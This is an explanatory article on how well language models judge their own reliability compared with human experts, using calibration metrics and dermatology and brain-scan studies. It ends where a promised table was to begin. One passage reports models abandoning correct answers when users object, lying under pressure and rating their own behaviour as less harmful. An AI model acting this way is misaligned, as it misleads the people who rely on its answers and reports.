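# Language models' ability to judge their own competence relative to human experts

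## What it means to know how reliable one is

Language models now answer questions that specialists spend their careers studying, and they are sometimes right where the specialist is wrong. To judge its competence relative to a human expert, a model has to tell whether its own answer to a particular question is more likely to be correct than the expert's. Psychologists study part of this ability in people as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge, and much of the vocabulary used for language models comes from their work. The ability matters wherever software handles some cases itself and passes others to a professional.

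A physician reads the description of a patient with a red face and diagnoses papulopustular rosacea, the form with pimple-like bumps. A model reads the same description and diagnoses erythematotelangiectatic rosacea, the form in which lasting redness and visible small vessels dominate. If the model has to decide which diagnosis goes in the patient's file, it needs an estimate of its own reliability on this question, an estimate of the physician's, and a rule for comparing the two.

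Such disagreements are common enough to count. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them the answers of a system that looks up and cites medical sources. Before seeing those answers, the physicians were right in 521 of 736 decisions (70.8%). The system was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the physician was right and the system wrong in 48. Always taking the system's answer would therefore have been right 644 times (87.5%), more often than always taking the physician's, but would have discarded 48 correct diagnoses or treatments. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have been right 692 times (94%). The physicians made the final choice in the experiment and were right 82.6% of the time, less often than the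 system alone. Few experiments have the model choose between its own answer and that of a real, named person.

Machines increasingly outperform human experts on average. Reuters reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that Microsoft researchers had published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Such an average is a sensible starting point for choosing between the tool and a physician, but it does not identify the cases in which the physician is right and the tool is wrong.

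A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, at each step computing a probability for every possible next piece. Developers build it in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to continue them, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using further examples and rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct sum. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training tends to damage that calibration.

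### Calibration and discrimination

To measure how well a model knows its own reliability, researchers need, for each question $i$, a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The confidence may come from the model's internal probabilities or from the text it writes ("I am 80% sure"). Confidence expressed in text is called stated confidence.

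Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

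$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

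Discrimination is something else, namely the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Its common measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In spite of the name it has a simple reading, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer received more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. With ties counting as half,

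$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Steyvers and Peters report a score of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on multiple-choice questions.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

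$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that put 50% on everything would score 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average a forecaster gets the lowest score by reporting the true probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not, because a model can bring it close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

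A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration.

### One hundred questions

Two imaginary models show how useful the measures are when a human expert is available. Both answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. Model B gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, 57 of them right, and 60% confidence to the other 40, 13 of them right.

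Model A has an ECE of zero, since its confidence and its accuracy are both 70%. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$.

Model B is underconfident on the 60 answers (90% confidence, 95% right) and much more overconfident on the 40 (60% confidence, 32.5% right), so its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.275 = 0.14$. For the AUROC, there are $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in $57 \times 27 = 1{,}539$ of them, and another 522 are ties, which count as half each and add 261. The AUROC is therefore $1{,}800 / 2{,}100$, or about 0.86. The Brier score is 0.148.

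| | Model A | Model B | Model B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70% on all 100 | 90% on 60, 60% on 40 | 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 |
| Right answers | 70 | 57 + 13 | 57 + 13 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.148 | 0.116 |

If an expert who is right 80% of the time on any of these questions has time for only 40, Model B can hand over the 40 answers in which it has low confidence. It keeps 57 right answers and the expert adds 32, for a total of 89. Model A is the better judge of itself by ECE, but its confidence scores give no basis for choosing which questions to hand over. If it hands over 40 at random, the expected total is 42 + 32 = 74.

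The gain would remain even if Model B were less accurate than Model A. If Model B got only eight of the 40 doubtful questions right instead of 13, the joint total would still be 89, because the expert answers those questions. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* derives general conditions under which a less accurate agent improves joint decisions because it is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

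Calibration matters again when the model has to compare its confidence with someone else's accuracy. If the expert is right only half the time, Model B's 60% now looks better than the expert's 50%, so a model that relied on its stated confidence would keep all 100 questions and get 70 right. Handing the 40 doubtful questions to the expert would raise the total to 77. This fault is comparatively easy to repair. Anyone with a record of graded answers can relabel Model B's 90% as 95% and its 60% as 32.5%, which removes the calibration error, as the last column of the table shows. Relabelling doesn't help Model A, because it gives every answer the same label.

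ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress. If all of Model B's answers go into a single bin, its underconfidence on the 60 partly cancels its overconfidence on the 40, and the ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.08 even though the model hasn't changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless treat calibration as more useful than ranking in deployment. That is defensible when a reader sees one answer with one confidence number and has to decide how far to believe it. For deciding which cases to hand over, ranking seems to me more useful.

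 Brain scans supply the evidence.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly downloadable models on 3,888 single slices from brain scans. Each model answered whether a slice contained a tumour or gross abnormality and gave its confidence. The researchers then tried every possible confidence cut-off above which a clinic might accept the model's answer, leaving the rest to a clinician. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, no cut-off kept the error rate among any model's accepted answers to 5% or less. With 10% allowed, a clinic could accept Gemma-4-12B's answers on 24.4% of the slices, and no other model's on more than 2.5%. These results favour the models, because the researchers chose the cut-offs knowing which answers were correct. Recalibrating the confidences without changing their order would not have improved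 the results, because the cut-offs would still produce the same sets of accepted answers.

Gemma-4-12B's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave. Whether or not it was right, its confidence averaged 0.97 when it reported a tumour and about 0.91 when it reported none. Every report of a tumour in a healthy volunteer is an error, so in that group the model was more confident when wrong than when right, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82. Among the patients, 70% of whose slices showed an abnormality, the correlation was positive. These are fairly small models working from single slices, and a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. But the reversal shows that a discrimination score depends on the set of cases as well as the model, so a score measured in one clinic may not hold in another.

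Servajean and Servajean point out that a model that is better at a task also has more information for judging its own answers, so it may have a higher AUROC than another model without being better at self-assessment. For two-option tasks, psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which expresses in standard deviations how well someone tells the two kinds of item apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings in the data. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings use all the available information. The ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three simple language tasks were all between 0.5 and 1. This correction is right for studying self-assessment as a skill, but the plain AUROC is arguably enough for choosing between a model and a physician, because a useful warning helps the patient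 whether it comes from skill at the task or skill at self-assessment.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Everything so far concerns a model's view of itself, but in ordinary speech "overconfidence" also covers a mistaken view of one's rank. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three meanings that psychologists had conflated. Overestimation is thinking one performed better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher than one does, as when she believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is right. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true value less than half the time.

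On a single question with a right and a wrong answer, overestimation and overprecision coincide, because being too sure of the answer also means expecting too good a result. Researchers can separate the two by collecting estimates over a set of questions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this by asking language models to estimate how many of ten questions they would get right. They also measured overplacement, but they compared the model with roles it played itself, such as an expert or a layman, rather than with people who took the test.

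Moore and Healy compute overplacement by taking the lead that someone expects to have over another person and subtracting the actual lead. With $\hat{x}$ for an expected score and $x$ for a real one,

$$\text{overplacement} = (\hat{x}_{\text{self}} - \hat{x}_{\text{other}}) - (x_{\text{self}} - x_{\text{other}})$$

A model that expects to get 70 of 100 questions right, and does, has not overestimated itself. If it also expects a dermatologist to get 55, and she gets 80, its overplacement is $(70 - 55) - (70 - 80) = 25$ questions, and it will overrule her when it should defer to her. Another model might expect 85 for itself and 95 for her, with the same real scores of 70 and 80. It overestimates both by 15, so its overplacement is zero and it correctly ranks her higher. Errors about others are to be expected because one usually has worse information about them than about oneself, as Moore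 and Healy argue for people.

A model can be well calibrated about its own accuracy and still misjudge, by any amount, how it compares with human experts. If it correctly estimates that it has a 70% chance of being right, it has reason to answer the question itself when the available physician would be right 60% of the time, and to defer to her when she would be right 85% of the time.

Whether Model B should hand over its 40 doubtful questions also depends on which questions the expert gets right, not just on her average score. Suppose she again gets 80 of the 100 questions right. If she is right on all 60 of the questions where the model is confident but only 20 of the doubtful ones, handing her the doubtful 40 gives a joint total of 77, which is worse than the 80 she would get by answering everything. If she is instead right on 40 of the 60 and all of the doubtful 40, the same policy gives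 97.

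## Where a model's confidence comes from

Model A and Model B were hypothetical, as were their confidence scores. Getting a confidence score from a real model requires choosing a method, and different methods can give quite different scores for the same answer.

### Reading confidence out of a model

The most direct method uses the probabilities with which the model generates its text. Suppose the model is given the description of the patient with the red face and four diagnoses labelled A to D, and has to reply with a letter. The probability of the letter it chooses can serve as its confidence. This takes only one run, but the user needs access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The answer also has to be short, because in free text a model can word one diagnosis in many ways. The probability is then spread over all the wordings, so a low probability for one wording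 doesn't necessarily mean low confidence in the diagnosis.

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. The researchers tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. When answer options were labelled with letters, the largest model's probabilities were close to its actual accuracy on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and this calibration generally improved with model size. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely even after seeing five worked examples. Although its probabilities were a good guide to which listed answer was best, they were a poor guide to whether any of them was right, which matters in a clinic because the correct diagnosis may well be missing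 from the list.

Post-trained models tend to put too much probability on their favourite option. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single adjustment largely repaired this on three tests. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme when $T$ is above 1:

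$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the raw scores of two options differ by 4, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 98% at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 83% at $T = 2.5$, the value that worked for the Anthropic models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Finding the right temperature requires a set of graded answers.

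Another method is to have the model write a free-text answer, then show it the question and answer again and ask whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is called P(True). This works for answers of any form, and it allows the model to reject an answer outright. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, the scores were poorly calibrated without worked examples, and most were near 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, although less for long answers such as computer code. The weakness of P(True) is that the same model writes and judges the answer, so it may miss its own mistakes. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

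Stated confidence is the easiest score to get, because a user can simply ask the model for it. But the model generates this number like any other text, and nothing forces it to match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. Kumaran and colleagues compared the two measures in four models and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Agreement across repeated samples needs no access to probabilities either. One asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often the most common answer comes back. This multiplies the cost, and with free text one also has to decide which answers mean the same thing. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can compute the agreement directly from the probabilities of the $M$ options. One such measure, output consistency, is

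$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. A model that puts 97% on one of four diagnoses and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the favoured diagnosis is wrong, the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly. Checking whether its repeated answers agree cannot reveal this error, because the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

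Finally, researchers can estimate confidence from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the model's answer is or will be right. Probes can detect information that doesn't appear in the output. However, they require access to the model's internals and a large set of graded answers, and they may learn only that certain kinds of question are hard.

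*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, P(True) without training had an ECE of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.807. Stated confidence was somewhat better calibrated (ECE 0.160) and discriminated about as well (AUROC 0.805). A language model trained on roughly 10,000 of Llama's graded answers had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.857. Training removed nearly all the calibration error but improved the ranking of the answers only modestly.

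### Training a model to predict what it knows

To decide whether to attempt a question, a model needs in-advance confidence, an estimate of its chance of success before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce this estimate, which they called P(IK), short for the probability that "I know" the answer. They had each model answer every question in a trivia set 30 times. The target for each question was the fraction of answers that were right, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds. They added a small output unit to the network and trained the whole network to predict the target from the question alone.

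The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but their calibration varied on other subjects. The table shows results for the largest model after training on trivia only and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
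| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia, the model could rank arithmetic questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly. Its mediocre Brier score there came mostly from confidence at the wrong level, which a batch of graded answers would correct. On passage completion, both the ranking and the level were poor. The model gave uniformly low confidence to a task it could often do, so its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. A good record in one specialty is therefore a poor guarantee that such a model will judge its own competence well in a new one.

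P(IK) responded to information in the prompt, although its training had contained only bare questions. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Correct hints for maths problems also raised P(IK). Incorrect hints raised it less, and hints that belonged to other problems lowered it.

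### Confidence signals inside the network

Interpretability researchers have found signals inside language models that separate what a model knows from what it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activations into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at once. One component was active almost exclusively on known names, such as LeBron James, and another on unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. Both components distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

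Ferrando and colleagues artificially turned up the components to test whether they affect the model's behavior. With the unknown-name component turned up, the chat version of the smallest model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. With the known-name component turned up, it invented facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had found the components in the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the assistant to act on a signal that already existed.

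In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses to answer by default. According to their explanation, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about something familiar activates features that inhibit this default, and the model answers. Sometimes the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, and the recognition still switches off the refusal, so the model makes something up. The same error could plausibly occur with an obscure complication of a well-known disease. An August 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also reports that role-playing as a child raises the "I don't know" signal even on a question whose answer the model knows.

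Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in Gemma 3 27B using factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 the preference was weak. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups, then added this difference to its activations on 500 other questions or subtracted it from them. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions when its activations were left unchanged, on 66.5% when the researchers subtracted the difference at full strength, and on 7.0% when they added it.

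This is good evidence that the signal controls abstention, although the method favours that result because the researchers chose the direction by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining. The signal was a weak guide to correctness. Between the two extremes, the model answered an additional 59.5% of the questions, but the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that it got about half of the additional questions right, so it had been abstaining on many it could answer. A probe on activations from just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model abstains because of its internal confidence and has no privileged access to whether its answer is correct.

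### Whether this is knowledge of oneself

A teacher can often predict which exam questions a pupil will miss, because some questions are hard for everyone. A model that predicts its own errors may likewise be relying only on how hard the questions are in general.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would put on the correct option. Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, predictions from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of training. Some of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated predictions.

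The models predicted their own accuracy better when the test questions were close to the training questions. After training on some kinds of arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B predicted its accuracy on a closely related kind almost perfectly (0.99). When it was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions followed the consistency of its answers (0.94) more closely than their accuracy (0.81). It never predicted less than a 25% chance of being right, the rate for blind guessing, even on the many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option and its real chance was close to zero. Models trained on arithmetic also based their predictions on consistency when tested on science or medicine.

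Yax and colleagues describe tracking consistency as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They liken tracking accuracy to a third-person view, in which the model has learned from its record which topics it is good at, as an outsider could. Consistency carries over to new subjects and is useful wherever the model's firm beliefs are mostly true. But if a model firmly holds a wrong diagnosis in an unfamiliar specialty, its trained confidence will be high even though it should defer to the physician. Human confidence may have a similar basis. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they had seen reflected the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

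If a model has special information about itself, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own correctness and each other's on MMLU. When the predictor was given the answer along with the question, Qwen was more accurate for both models, presumably because it could answer more of the questions itself. When the predictor was given only the question, the two were about equally good. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. That comparison is weak evidence, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have done about as well. Their more informative result came from training a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. It predicted Llama3-70B's correctness on MMLU far better than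 Llama's own untrained confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher.

A model's activations can carry slightly more information about whether its own factual answers are correct than another model's activations do, but questions that both models get right or both get wrong can hide this advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. On the factual questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations gave slightly better predictions. In an analysis of four models, the gain in AUROC on two sets of trivia questions was between 0.015 and 0.034.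 There was no gain in maths. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem is visible in the problem itself.

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in two models with different training data. On trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, each model's P(IK) was about six percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. The choice between a model and a physician also matters when only one of them is right, so even a small signal specific to the model's own knowledge is relevant. But these experiments compared models only with other models.

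In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour more broadly, including how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects and how often they lie under pressure. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour when they were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The correlation was just as high (0.28) when they were asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was more accurate still (0.35), though averaging also reduces noise. The leading models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than the smaller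 ones. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict it but also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

One of the study's nine tests dealt directly with competence by asking models to predict their accuracy in different exam subjects. When the models could see the questions, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.43 for predictions about themselves and 0.40 for predictions about AI agents in general. Averaging the other models' real results gave 0.83. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could have added little to the predictions. The models' bias is more troubling, because they predicted higher exam scores and less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than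 when asked about AI agents in general.

Other experiments have found a real advantage. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models on their own past behaviour and found that they predicted their own answers to hypothetical questions better than other models could. Without such training, most models predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted another model's, and only GPT-4o did better, by a small margin, than always guessing the most common answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering and so have no private reasoning text to draw on.

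Both results concern what a model will do, not whether it is right. A model could predict with certainty that it will diagnose erythematotelangiectatic rosacea and still be unable to judge whether the physician's diagnosis is better.

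## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A physician who asks a chatbot for a second opinion sees a diagnosis and, if she asks, a confidence such as "85%", but not the model's probabilities or activations. Steyvers and Peters regard stated confidence as the true test of a model's metacognition, because an outside observer has to infer uncertainty from indirect measures.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Two of the sets were general-knowledge and science quizzes. Two came from entrance exams: the reading section of the SAT, for American colleges, and the logic puzzles of the LSAT, for law schools. In the fifth, HaluEval, the models rated ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately wrong. The researchers built the sixth, LifeEval, themselves.

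This nine-point gap combines errors in both directions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the science quiz and the SAT questions, and most were overconfident on the logic puzzles and HaluEval. Models with similar confidence could also differ widely in accuracy. On the 86 usable logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 81% confidence and got 42% right, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 82% confidence and got 97% right.

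For GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than the probability the models gave to the answer letter. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and once the reasoning has named option C, the probability of the letter C is close to 1, even if the reasoning was poor.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists described this pattern in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Testing models for this effect requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. LifeEval takes its measure from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age.

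A typical LifeEval question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states how sure it is that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the minimum age or the permitted error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. If the model guesses age $k$ for a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, its true chance of being within $r$ years is

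$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that this person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Each stated confidence can therefore be compared with an exact probability. The best possible guess also has a known chance of being right, and a question is harder when that chance is lower.

On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, where the guess could be off by up to 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their true chance of being right was 92.0%. Overconfidence like that on the hardest questions could lead a model to overrule a physician who is twice as likely to be right.

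The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the six chat models.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

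The two groups guessed almost equally well, and even perfect guesses would have averaged only 56.8%, so the difference comes from their confidence. The last row gives a regression slope, which is near 0 when confidence falls as much as the chance of success does and near 1 when confidence stays the same regardless of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with an average confidence of about 80%.

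Some reasoning models may have relied on memorized life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in half of o3's answers and over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memorization cannot explain the whole advantage, because the check found such use in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers, and that model's ECE on the answers with no sign of the tables was also 0.037.

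Reasoning models' advantage was much smaller on ordinary questions. Averaging the published figures for each model gives an ECE of 0.10 for reasoning models and 0.12 for chat models on the general-knowledge quiz, and 0.06 and 0.07 on the science quiz. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can calculate a probability from the question, as it can in LifeEval. The model has less to calculate with when it makes a diagnosis from a short description.

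How well confidence matches accuracy also depends on how models are asked for it. When Xu and colleagues had models state their confidence and give their answers in separate prompts, the models were significantly less overconfident on exam questions, and their confidence varied more with question difficulty.

### Why noise is enough

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the hard-easy effect, which can look like a failure to recognise hard questions. Suppose a model gets 30% of the questions right on the hard half of a test and 90% right on the easy half. The model has a clue about whether each question is hard or easy, but the clue is wrong a quarter of the time.

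When the clue points to an easy question, the model's chance of being right is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. When it points to a hard one, the chance is $0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If the model states exactly these figures, its ECE is zero. But if the same answers are sorted by true difficulty, average confidence on the hard questions is $0.75 \times 0.45 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.525$, against an accuracy of 30%. On the easy ones it is 67.5%, against 90%. The model is overconfident by 22.5 points on the hard half and underconfident by the same amount on the easy half, only because its clue is imperfect.

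More generally, let $p$ be the true chance of success on a group of questions and $\bar p$ its average over the test. If average confidence rises by only $\beta$ points for each point of accuracy, then

$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = b - (1-\beta)(p - \bar p)$$

where $b$ is the average overconfidence on the whole test. Whenever $\beta$ is below 1, overconfidence grows as questions get harder. Between the hardest and easiest LifeEval questions, the models' confidence rose by 46.3 points while their true chance rose by 82.4, so $\beta$ was about 0.56.

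Michael and colleagues favour this explanation for models as well as people. It accounts for the pattern but not for all of the average gap, because confidence and accuracy both average 60% in the example above. A test with mostly hard questions would produce a gap, and they attribute part of their nine-point gap to this.

Noise in judging difficulty only partly explains the LifeEval results, because the question states how much error is allowed. A chat model that reports almost the same confidence of being within one year as within 20 has all the information it needs but fails to turn it into a probability. The reasoning models' results suggest that this failure can be fixed.

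### Models and people on the same questions

Whether a model is more overconfident than a person depends a good deal on the task. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They gave the problems to five models and to paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The people got 66% right and estimated that they had got 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people, and OpenAI's o1 was slightly more accurate. But every model was far more overconfident, with o1 overestimating its accuracy by 20 points and GPT-3.5 by 60.

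People also used the scale differently from the models, and their advantage came from admitting when they didn't know. They gave themselves a 50% chance in nearly 35% of their answers, and were right in 54% of those cases. When they said they were completely sure, they were right only 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 at that level of confidence.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues showed people a model's answer and let them revise their own. Participants' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Their overconfidence also rose, by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

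*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favorable to the models. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers ran five studies in which people and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches depicted, and answered two kinds of trivia. In 24 comparisons of how far estimated scores were from actual scores, the models did better than people 13 times, equally well four times and worse seven times. In 28 comparisons of AUROC, they did better ten times, equally well 14 times and worse four times. Confidence rarely separated right answers from wrong ones well, for either people or models. On one trivia test, the people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the best model's was 0.65.

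In three of the studies, participants estimated their score before the main round and again after it, without learning how they had done. Each cell below gives the estimate before, the real score and the estimate after.

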